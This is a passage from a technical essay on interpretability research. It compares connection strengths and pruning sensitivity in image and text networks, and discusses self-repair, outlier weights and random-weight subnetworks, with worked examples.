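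*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, replaces these with smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and is the product of one column and one row, like the two in the example. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network predicts how necessary each piece is for a given input. The method then weakens the unnecessary pieces by random amounts, and training penalizes any change in the output.

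Random tests may miss the worst combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces. If two pieces have cancelling effects, so that they can be removed together but not separately, both therefore count as necessary.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It split the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back, into about 10,000 active pieces. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token. Many pieces respond to a recognizable kind of input. Those in the attention layers often span several heads, and one pair works together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also changed one of the model's behaviours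 in a predictable way by editing its parameters by hand.

The decomposition is still only approximate:

| Pieces used | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The pieces also withstand only a limited attack. The adversary moved the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 3.8 after 80 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance wouldn't be desirable, because an unrestricted adversary could break even a correct decomposition by exploiting noise. So nobody yet knows how much resistance to require.

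The method lost less performance than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained for the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for. The developers call the approach more or less ready for models that people care about in a post on *interpreting language model parameters*, but their evidence so far comes from a model that is tiny by current standards.

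Changing the units doesn't remove interference either. Pieces in different layers still interact through the shared residual stream, and Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to contain the same kinds of interference.

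## Comparing image-recognition and text-generation networks

The available evidence doesn't show that text-generation networks have stronger connections than image-recognition networks. Liu makes the most direct claim that they do, based on measurements of LuminaNet networks trained on each task, which found much stronger connections for text. But most of the text networks were wider than the image networks, all of them were trained differently, and removing the connections often harmed the image networks more. In better-controlled experiments, vision and language models benefit almost equally from sparsity, and the difficulty of a task can matter even when the architecture and the kind of data stay the same.

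### The claim about LuminaNet

A LuminaNet connection is a matrix between two clusters of units, and its strength is the matrix's Frobenius norm. The matrix is square, with as many rows and columns as the network's width. When the loss stops falling during training, the network can split clusters, add units to them, connect two clusters or prune connections.

Liu trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and text networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The text networks had stronger connections, and Liu gives two explanations. First, splitting was disabled for text, so the clusters had to rely on connections to exchange information. Second, Liu considers generating language more demanding than recognizing images because language has long-range dependencies and complex syntax.

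The difference in connection strength could come from the task or from the experimental choice to disable splitting. Training an image network without splitting would help distinguish these explanations, because its connections should be as strong as the text network's if splitting accounts for the difference. Comparing networks that differ in both splitting and task can't show which explanation is correct.

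A larger norm doesn't show that a connection can transform its input in more diverse ways, though Liu also takes it as a sign of this. A matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0) has a norm of 10 but passes on only one of its two inputs, while a matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) has a smaller norm of 7.1 and passes on both.

### What else differed

The networks had the same optimizer, AdamW, and the same learning rate of 0.001. Much of the rest was different:

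| | Image networks | Text networks |
|---|---|---|
| Width in the main results | 10 to 128 | 256 and 384 |
| Weights per connection | 100 to 16,384 | 65,536 and 147,456 |
| Clusters | 12 at the start, 17 to 106 at the end | 32 throughout |
| Input to each cluster | A 16 × 16 patch of one colour channel | One token |
| Splitting | Enabled | Disabled |
| Connections at the start | None | None or many |
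| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 12,800 |
| Passes through the data | Up to 10,000 | 1 |

Width alone can produce a large gap, because the norm grows with the number of entries. Going from width 84 to width 384 multiplies the norm by 4.6 if the typical weight stays the same size, and by 2.1 if it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the width.

The norms can be estimated from the settings alone, without any information about the tasks. If the weights start with a standard deviation of one over the square root of the width, an untrained connection has a norm of about 9.2 at width 84 and 19.6 at width 384. After long training, the typical weight should approach the weight-decay equilibrium described earlier, which for AdamW is about √(η/(2λ)), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This is 0.1 with the image settings and 0.071 with the text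 settings, and multiplying by the width gives norms of 8.4 and 27. These idealized figures suggest that the wider text network would have connections two to three times as strong even if the two tasks had identical requirements.

Liu's chart of connection strengths covers image networks of width 10, 84 and 128 and text networks of width 128, 256 and 384. The two networks of width 128 can be compared without a difference in width, since their connections are the same size. The text network has stronger weight decay, which should if anything make its norms smaller. If its connections are still stronger, neither width nor weight decay can be the reason. But Liu discusses all six networks together, and the two of width 128 still differ in splitting, training length and the other settings.

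Training length also affects the comparison. With the image settings, the norms take on the order of 1/(ηλ) = 20,000 steps to settle. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 10,000 passes are about 490,000 steps, more than enough for connections that formed early. The text networks made only one pass through their data, so their norms may still reflect their initial values. In both kinds of network, connections added late have had less time to change.

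LuminaNet also averages the signals that reach a cluster, which makes the norm a poor guide to a connection's effect. Suppose one cluster has ten incoming connections, each with a norm of 10, and another has two, each with a norm of 5. After division by the number of connections, the effective norms are 1 and 2.5, so the connections that look weaker can have the larger effect. The formula sometimes includes the cluster's own input in the average, which changes the divisor slightly. The average number of incoming connections per cluster ranges from 1.1 in the image network of width 10 to 9.9 in one of the text networks of width 256. But it is similar in the networks of width 84 and 384, so averaging can't explain much of the difference between those.

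The pruning rule adds a selection effect. LuminaNet deletes a connection if its norm is below 90% of the average for its cluster. If a cluster's incoming connections have norms of 4, 5 and 6, the threshold is 4.5, so the weakest is deleted. This raises the average from 5 to 5.5, although the remaining weights have not changed. A network that has pruned more often can therefore seem to have stronger connections. Comparing the remaining connections in two networks is fair only if both were pruned similarly.

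The easiest useful test would be to retrain the image network of width 128 with splitting disabled and with the text network's weight decay. If its norms rose to the level of the text network's, these changes could explain the difference without appealing to the difficulty of language. If they didn't, the next step would be to match training length, pruning and the number of incoming connections.

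### What happened when Liu removed the connections

Liu also removed every connection between clusters and measured how often the network's top prediction was correct. The results don't follow the norms. The third column below gives the share of the network's parameters in those connections, calculated from their number and width.

| Network | Connections | Share of parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative loss |
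|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, width 10 | 119 | 3% | 69.3% | 32.7% | 53% |
| Image, width 84 | 119 | 45% | 74.0% | 23.3% | 68% |
| Image, width 128 | 82 | 43% | 72.8% | 29.1% | 60% |
| Text, width 256, no initial connections | 125 | 53% | 47.3% | 34.9% | 26% |
| Text, width 384, no initial connections | 178 | 59% | 52.9% | 41.6% | 21% |
| Text, width 256, many initial connections | 316 | 71% | 49.1% | 5.0% | 90% |
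| Text, width 384, many initial connections | 149 | 51% | 53.4% | 0.4% | 99% |

The relative loss was 53–68% across the five image networks. It was much lower in text networks that started with no connections and grew them, and nearly 100% in text networks that started with many.

Whether the clusters started with connections strongly affected the ablation results, even though the task was the same. According to Liu, the two text networks of width 384 ended up with very similar wiring and had perplexities of 8.70 and 8.40. Liu's explanation is that clusters without initial connections first learned to predict the next token on their own, from the single token each could see, while clusters connected from the beginning never had to learn this. The ablation therefore measures how a network came to divide up the work, as well as what its task requires.

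These percentages also don't account for guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with its ten equally common classes, but only about 0.02% on text if the guess is random among 4,096 tokens. For the image network of width 84, subtracting 10 points from both accuracies raises the relative loss from 68% to 79%. Across the image networks, the corrected losses are 62–79%. Subtracting 0.02 points hardly changes the figures for text. A fairer baseline for text would be the accuracy of always guessing the most common token, which is higher than 0.02%.

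Perplexity shows the collapse more clearly. The width-384 text network that started with many connections had a perplexity of about ten billion without them. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of only 4,096, so the network hadn't just lost information about the text. It was making confident mistakes, probably because its clusters were receiving inputs unlike any in training.

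The averaging may have contributed to the damage. On the first pass, LuminaNet adds a cluster's own input to the signals from its incoming connections and divides by the number of terms. If the ablation also recalculates the divisor, removing five connections makes the cluster's own input six times as large, and this change in scale would cause some of the damage. Replacing each connection's signal with its average, while keeping the divisor fixed, would separate the effect of scale from the effect of losing the connections.

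### Pruning vision and language models in the same way

Pruning studies instead measure how many weights a network can lose. They treat each weight as a connection, so their results don't directly test Liu's claim about matrices. But if text required more of a network's connections than images do, language models should tolerate less pruning than image-recognition networks.

Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared pruning methods on two large tasks, classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and translating English into German with a transformer. Across more than 4,000 experiments, they tried magnitude pruning, random pruning and two more complicated methods. Variational dropout learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and removes the noisiest weights. L0 regularization penalizes the number of nonzero weights.

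The methods ranked differently on translation and image recognition. For translation, magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity, while variational dropout and L0 regularization were better at low to moderate sparsity. On ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, variational dropout was usually at least as good as magnitude pruning. L0 regularization failed on ResNet-50, and in hundreds of runs the network either kept all its weights or did about as well as random guessing.

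Gale and colleagues traced part of the difference between image and language networks to how they distributed pruning across layers, rather than to a difference in which kinds of weights are important. They had removed the same fraction of weights from every layer, and ResNet-50's first layer contains only 0.037% of its parameters. At 98% sparsity, this layer had 188 weights left, fewer than three per output channel. When they left the first layer unpruned, limited pruning of the last layer to 80% and trained for 1.5 times as long, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsity levels. At 80% sparsity, accuracy was 76.52%, compared with 76.69% for the dense network.

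An apparent difference between tasks may come from one small layer in one architecture. Gale and colleagues also scored the tasks in different units. They measured image recognition by accuracy and translation by BLEU, which compares the output with human translations. It isn't obvious whether losing one BLEU point is worse than losing one point of accuracy.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) avoided several of these problems in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* by using transformers for both tasks and pruning them in the same way, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. The vision models classified images from a set of 4 billion, and the language models learned to fill in missing pieces of web text. The researchers varied model size, training length and sparsity across 112 vision runs and 48 language runs.

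The same formula described the loss in both cases:

L = (a_S·(1 − S)^b_S + c_S)·(1/N)^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

Here S is the sparsity, N is the number of remaining weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for vision and language. The first term falls as the model gets larger, and the second falls as the amount of training data grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain however large the model or dataset became. Sparsity appears only in the first term, as a factor that multiplies the effect of model size.

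The benefit of sparsity can therefore be expressed as an equivalent dense model size. Suppose a vision transformer starts with 40 million weights and ends with 10 million. At this 75% sparsity, the fitted gain is 2.17, so the pruned model should perform like a dense model with 2.17 times as many weights, or 21.7 million, trained on the same data.

| Sparsity | Equivalent dense size, vision | Equivalent dense size, language |
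|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 × N | 1.59 × N |
| 75% | 2.17 × N | 2.16 × N |
| 87.5% | 2.63 × N | 2.63 × N |

Frantar and colleagues think the agreement to within 0.01 is probably a coincidence, but the general similarity is still striking. Converting the results to equivalent size avoids comparing a unit of loss on images with a unit of loss on text. The converted results show no sign that language needs a denser network.

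The two tasks differ more in how much training is needed before pruning is worth the computation. If training a sparse model takes as much computation as training a dense one, 50% sparsity becomes worthwhile after about 5 times the most efficient amount of training for a dense model in vision, and about 70 times in language. If the hardware could skip every zero during training, these figures would be less than 2 for vision and less than 3 for language. But the thresholds also depend on how quickly each task benefits from more data, so we can't conclude from them that language models have more important weights.

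These experiments are limited evidence about trained text generators. The networks filled in missing text rather than writing from left to right, and they could adapt as weights were removed. The results therefore concern how many weights a network needs, not how much deleting weights after training would damage it. One-shot magnitude pruning does badly damage large language models, but it did much less damage to the GPT-2 trained without outlier activations, so working with text doesn't necessarily make a network this fragile.

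Frantar and colleagues also explain why many older comparisons favoured sparse networks. Pruning usually involves extra training, which would improve a large transformer even without pruning. A model trained for 100,000 steps and then pruned by half should be compared with a dense model half its original size, trained for 200,000 steps plus whatever computation the pruning took. Comparisons between tasks need the same caution, because extra training may help a text model more than an image model that has already learned nearly all it can from its data.

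### Easy and hard tasks in the same network

If harder tasks require stronger connections, networks trained on a hard image task should have stronger connections than networks trained on an easy one. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues tested this in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), using small networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Each network learned to distinguish two classes, which looked very different in the easy task and alike in the hard task, according to a standard measure of image similarity. For handwritten digits, the easy task was 0 against 7 and the hard task was 7 against 9. The researchers also used pictures of clothing, and they trained each network from 100 random starting points.

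With digits, the weights were more spread out for the hard task, as Liu's explanation would predict, but with clothing they were more spread out for the easy task. The architecture and training procedure were the same, so Jankowski and colleagues concluded that weight statistics alone can't reliably measure how complex a task is. A difference in norms between two tasks is therefore weak evidence that one is harder, even in a much cleaner experiment than LuminaNet's.

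Damaging the networks gave more consistent results. When the researchers deleted the smallest weights, accuracy fell much sooner on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. They also binarized the networks by replacing every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The networks for easy tasks remained fairly accurate, but accuracy on the hard tasks fell to about 50%, which is chance with two classes.

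Binarizing makes the smallest weights as strong as the largest, so this collapse doesn't necessarily show that hard tasks depend on the exact sizes of the weights. Suppose a unit has weights of 1, −0.1 and −0.1, and all three inputs are 1. Its weighted sum is 0.8, but binarizing changes the sum to −1, which has the wrong sign. Deleting the two small weights before binarizing would keep the sum positive, at 1.

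As the researchers deleted more of the smallest weights, the binarized networks for hard tasks suddenly recovered their accuracy. At some sparsity levels, they were more accurate than the networks with their original weights. Reversing the signs of some of the smallest weights also improved the binarized networks. If the collapse in accuracy had come from losing valuable information in these weights, deleting them or reversing their signs should have made it worse. Much of the collapse must have come from exaggerating weights that ought to be small.

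In another test, Jankowski and colleagues shuffled the sizes of the weights while keeping the pattern of signs. This hardly affected the easy tasks but greatly reduced accuracy on the hard ones. They then repeated both tests on every pair of digits. Binarizing hardly affected the network for 0 and 3, but it reduced accuracy on 1 and 7 to around 50%. The original networks were more than 98% accurate on each pair, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain much of this variation. Binarizing and shuffling tended to reduce accuracy on the same pairs.

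The researchers propose using the drop in accuracy as a measure of difficulty for any kind of data. They also applied their tests to DistilBERT, a language model with about 65 million parameters, after training it to find names in text. Its early layers were much more fragile than its later ones. This was only one task, and it wasn't text generation, so the result doesn't show whether language is harder than image recognition. It does show that the choice of layer could easily affect a comparison between the two.

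### Do small weights matter more for difficult tasks?

Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Junk DNA Hypothesis* that small weights in language models hold knowledge essential for difficult tasks. The title refers to parts of the genome that once seemed useless. The researchers varied difficulty in several ways, including the number of options in a multiple-choice question, the length of the text a model had to search for an answer, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the gap between human and model performance. Deleting the smallest weights generally reduced accuracy more on harder tasks.

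For example, Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was tested on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, up to 14% of its weights could be deleted without any loss of accuracy. Without examples, the same pruning reduced accuracy. The pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda produced the same general pattern, and their advantage over magnitude pruning was larger on easy tasks than on hard ones. Tests that contain mostly easy questions may therefore exaggerate the benefit of a better method for scoring weights.

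Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Yin and colleagues report the drop as a fraction of the original accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, and pruning reduces this to 20%:

| Number of options | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| 4 | 55% | 40% | 27% |

The model has lost the same knowledge in both cases, but the relative drop is nearly twice as large with four options. The relative drop would therefore show more damage on the "harder" version even if pruning affected both equally. The test with worked examples is better evidence because every question has the same number of options regardless of the prompt.

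Another of their tests made a task harder by providing less fine-tuning data. They pruned a language model, kept the deleted weights at zero and trained the rest on the task. With less data, the pruned model fell further behind the unpruned one. Yin and colleagues describe the damage as irreversible on difficult tasks, but a model trained on few examples also has less opportunity to recover. Showing that the loss is permanent would require giving the pruned model much more training and finding that it still performed worse than the unpruned one.

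It is also unclear whether small weights are special or hard tasks are simply more sensitive to any damage. Jankowski and colleagues found that adding random noise to all the weights also did more harm on the hard tasks. This makes sense if the two classes differ only slightly, because a small error can then change the answer. But Yin and colleagues found that quantization, which stores every weight less precisely, didn't do steadily more damage as tasks got harder. That suggests deletion has some effect of its own, at least in their language models.

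In the Qwen3-8B results described earlier, pruning did more harm in Swahili than in English, which fits the broader claim that pruning does more harm on difficult material. But the pruning scores came from English text, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

If an image network and a text network differ in the share of weights they can lose without becoming less accurate, the difference could come from their particular tasks. A language model answering easy questions might safely lose a larger share than an image classifier distinguishing similar breeds of dog, and this would be weak evidence of a general difference between language and vision.

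### How to make a fair comparison

A fair comparison should change the task and keep almost everything else the same. The following design would do this for connections defined as whole matrices or single weights.

1. **Use the same architecture and training.** A transformer can process both kinds of data if images are cut into patches that play the role of tokens. The width, depth, sequence length, initialization, optimizer, weight decay, batch size and number of steps should all match. The input and output layers may need different sizes, so the comparison should leave them out.

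2. **Vary the difficulty and the type of output.** Image recognition and text generation differ in more than the kind of data, since recognition gives one label and generation has to predict a whole sequence. Adding text classification and image generation would separate these effects. Each of the four should have an easy and a hard version. If the hard image task and the hard text task both have stronger connections than the easy ones, difficulty is a better explanation than language.

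3. **Keep the same rules for changing connections.** It is simplest to let every network keep all its connections until training ends. If the networks can grow, split or prune themselves, the same rules should apply to both tasks, and the experimenter should record each connection's age. Measuring the norms before and after pruning would show how much of any difference comes from selecting the survivors.

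4. **Use scores that don't depend on scale.** For a matrix W that carries activations f to a module with total input s, a suitable score is

   share = mean of ‖W·f‖² / mean of ‖s‖²

If the module averages its inputs, W·f must first be divided by the number of inputs. A contribution with a typical size of 3 in a total of size 5 has a share of 9/25, or 0.36. Multiplying f by a constant and dividing W by the same constant leaves the share unchanged. Shares don't have to add up to 1, because contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. For single weights, the Fisher score has the advantage of using the same units for both tasks.

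5. **Compare the networks at an equal rise in loss.** The same sparsity can do very different amounts of damage, and a rise of 0.1 may mean more on one task than on another. One solution is to set the target as a fraction of the gap between the trained network's loss and the loss from knowing only how common each answer is. Suppose the image network has a loss of 0.80, and a predictor that knows only the class frequencies has a loss of 2.30. A tenth of the gap is 0.15. If the corresponding losses for text are 2.13 and 5.70, a tenth of the gap is 0.36. The experimenter would delete weights until each network reached its own target, then compare the densities. It is worth repeating this at several targets in case the curves cross. The deletions also need the random controls described earlier.

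6. **Train several networks for each task.** The hundreds of connections in one network all come from the same training run, so they don't count as hundreds of independent measurements. Suppose five image networks have an average share of 0.30 and five text networks have an average of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between networks on each task. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/5) = 0.032, so the difference of 0.06 is only 1.9 standard errors. That would justify training more networks, but not yet a claim that connections are stronger for text.

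## What strength says about where an ability lies

Even a fair comparison of connection strengths wouldn't show which connections store an ability. A connection can be large without being necessary for the ability, necessary without being sufficient to produce it, and sufficient without storing it, so each of these properties needs its own evidence.

### Four claims about one small network

Suppose a network answers questions about capital cities, and its score for "Paris" is

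g·(a·F + c·M) + d·Z

F is 1 if the question is about France, M is 1 if the preceding text mentions Paris, and each is otherwise 0. The input Z is always 0. The score for "Tokyo" has the same form, with a weight b for questions about Japan. The weights a, b, c and g are 1, and d is 10. The network gives any answer that scores above 0.5.

| Claim | True of | Why the next claim doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
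| It is large | d | Deleting d changes nothing, because Z is always 0 |
| The ability fails without it | g | On its own, g produces no answers |
| It is enough for the ability | c and g together | They answer "Paris" if the text mentions it, but contain nothing about France |
| It stores the ability | a | |

"Stores", the hardest of these terms to define, means here that training put the information specific to the ability into the values of those weights. If someone moved connection a to feed the score for "Tokyo", the network would give the wrong capital for France but still be right about Japan.

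A weight can also hold an ability even if it is small and deleting it leaves some answers correct. The weight a is the only one that links France to Paris, but it is a tenth the size of d, and the network still answers correctly without it when the text mentions Paris. A deletion test that used only such texts would miss a.

### When other parts take over

Real language models often keep an ability after losing the parts that normally support it. A standard test is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads supply much of the signal for the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the average margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate.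 Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. It also raised the question of which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that normally produces it or the one that takes over.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on general text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the fall in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Heads in the later layers of many models showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token,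 and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Possibly 30% of this repair came from the final normalization rather than from a backup. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and scales up everything left in the stream. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 10 rises by about 0.2.

A score can miss a backup completely. Take a network with a nonnegative input x and two paths:

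y = A + ReLU(x − A), where A = x

The main path supplies A = x, so the second path receives x − A = 0 and contributes nothing. Deleting the main path makes A zero, so the second path receives x and supplies it instead, leaving the output unchanged. Deleting only the second path also leaves the output unchanged. Each path therefore has a saliency of zero, but deleting both removes the output.

On every input, the second path looks like a dead unit. Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to distinguish from irrelevant components by their activations, derivatives and single-deletion effects in the intact model. Their method therefore measures each component twice:

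growth = effect of deleting it after the main parts are gone − effect of deleting it from the intact model

In the example, the growth is positive for the second path and zero for a dead unit. On GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed three different heads, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The method therefore detects backups for particular heads and not just general sensitivity to damage, but it can only be used once the main heads are known.

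### Backups or counterweights

Much of what looks like a backup switching on may be a later component no longer cancelling part of the deleted component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.6 times whatever the head adds. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the margin falls by only 0.4 even though no backup has switched on.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation for self-repair. A single deletion can't test the idea, so they vary the signal gradually. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in what it asserts, and ask the model for a verdict. They then set an upstream neuron to values between its activations on the two statements. On their scale, λ = 1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the value from the other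 statement. If a later component is a constant brake, its contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ·λ

A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. A backup that switches on only after serious damage would instead stay flat and then rise.

The researchers tested 81 later components in four language models, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at intermediate values fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the names task on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

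The two accounts can describe the same head. Suppose own is 0.6 and γ is −0.6. The head then contributes nothing in the intact model, where λ = 1, and 0.6 when the signal is gone. It looks like a dormant backup, but its response to the signal is linear throughout. The evidence for counterweights as a general explanation is still limited, because the researchers chose the 81 components for their links to words such as "true" and "false". The linear relationship also does not hold outside the normal range of activations.

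Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split its effect on the names task into separate terms:

fall in margin = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalization

Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the predicted name and lower it less after the damage. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten important heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization.

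They then compared models of the Pythia family after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Suppression available for release | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Change in margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |

A deletion test would suggest that these heads do nothing useful in the small model and a great deal in the large one, even though their direct contribution is the same. The same trend appeared in a second model family, but only for this kind of retrieval. Differences in deletion scores between a small and a large model may therefore reflect how well the rest of each network compensates for the deletion.

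Compensation also affects compression. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Parts that many abilities need

A connection can be essential to an ability without being specific to it. A computer needs a power supply to play chess, but it needs one for everything else too. The weight g plays this role in the capital-cities network, and a super weight is probably closer to a power supply than to a store of knowledge, since deleting it damages almost everything a model does.

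Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, found similarly broad damage when they removed the strongest components of attention matrices. Any matrix is a sum of components, each the product of a column and a row, and a component's singular value measures its strength. The Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the range of singular values in a random matrix. The researchers call values above that range outliers and the rest the bulk, and they set some values from each group to zero. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending, PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects.

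| Model | Components removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The first row shows that the model needs its outliers, but not that they store any of the three abilities. In Mistral-7B, the outliers hold about 87% of the squared weight in the query matrices and 85% in the output matrices. Removing them leaves so little that attention probably can't work normally on any task. The comparison with the bulk is also uneven, because the researchers ran it on a different model and removing as many bulk components as there were outliers took away only around a tenth of the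 squared weight.

In the last model, a component's strength did not indicate its importance. Removing weak components from the value matrices, which determine what information attention carries, reduced the model's MMLU score to chance, while removing 47,676 weak components from the output matrices lowered it by only 5.4 points. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the removal took roughly 15% of the squared weight in the value matrices and 8% in the output matrices. Even allowing for this, components that a random-matrix test would classify as noise clearly mattered.

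These weak components may store factual knowledge, which would explain why accuracy on PIQA hardly fell, or they may help the model match an answer to its letter. MMLU usually asks the model to choose a letter from A to D, while the other two tests compare the probabilities of whole answers. Accuracy on MMLU was close to 25% in all four groups of subjects, as it would be if the model still knew the facts but could no longer match an answer to its letter. Asking the same questions without letters would help separate the two explanations.

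The matrices rank differently when researchers delete their largest single weights. In LLaMA-3-8B, deleting unusually large weights from the key matrices lowered the MMLU score by 21.8 points, compared with 17.2 for the query matrices and 4.8 for the value matrices. The drop was largest for the key matrices even though the researchers deleted almost four times as many query weights. However, the paper gives two very different counts of the large query weights, 883,337 and 49,133, so the comparison per weight is less certain than the scores.

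A layer's importance can also change with the task. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, turned four language models into text encoders, which convert a text into a vector that represents its meaning. They could remove up to the last 30% of the layers with almost no loss in quality, although earlier work had found the final layer essential for generating text. They trained the models for 1,000 steps after removing the layers, so relearning may explain part of this result.

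Telling general support apart from storage therefore requires testing at least two abilities and deleting at least two sets of connections. In the capital-cities network, deleting a affects only France, deleting b affects only Japan, and deleting g affects both. If deleting one set of connections harms the first ability much more than the second, and deleting another set does the reverse, general damage can't easily explain both results.

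### Choosing connections without training weights

A network can perform a task even when the sizes of its weights were not learned. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, gave small image networks random weights and never changed them. Training adjusted only the probability of keeping each weight. The networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 75.4% when the weights were trained in the usual way.

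Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet. Their method gives every connection a score and works as follows:

1. In each layer, use only the 30% of connections with the highest scores.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each unit's input changed.
3. Raise a connection's score if its signal pushes the unit in the direction that reduces the loss, and lower the score if it pushes the other way.
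4. Repeat without changing any weight. Connections that are currently switched off also get new scores, so they can return.

| Network | Weights in use | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained normally | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained normally | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights of varied size | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random signs but equal sizes within each layer | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

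In the last network, every surviving weight in a layer has the same magnitude, so the weights within a layer can't be ranked by magnitude. Yet this network did better than the one whose weights varied in magnitude, and as well as a trained network with a similar number of weights. It did worse than the same architecture with trained weights.

These results don't show that the random network had the ability before the search, because the search itself could have learned it. Choosing 30% of 69 million connections involves about 61 million bits of information. The choice also determines the signs of the remaining weights, since the search can keep a random positive weight where a positive influence is useful and remove it where it isn't. The same caution applies to the circuits that researchers found by pruning.

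In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) allowed a little more freedom by selecting each connection's weight from eight fixed random values. A VGG-19 image classifier built this way reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even a very coarse choice of weights can be enough for a fairly demanding task.

### What signs carry

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much of a pruned network's success depends on the signs of its starting weights. Some pruned networks train well from their original starting values but badly from new random ones. Zhou and colleagues showed that new values worked about as well as the originals if they kept the original signs, even when all the weights in a layer had the same magnitude. However, this result is about how well a network trains, and it comes from small networks.

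For trained networks, the best evidence is the shuffling test by Jankowski and colleagues, in which shuffling the weights' sizes mattered on hard tasks but hardly at all on easy ones. In a control, they also shuffled the signs, keeping the number of positive and negative connections in each unit the same, and accuracy fell to chance. So accuracy depends on which connections are positive and which are negative, not just on how many of each a unit has.

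The language model DistilBERT had fragile early layers, but it kept its accuracy when every weight in its deeper layers was replaced with +1 or −1. For this task, differences in weight size in the deeper layers are therefore a poor guide to what those layers contribute.

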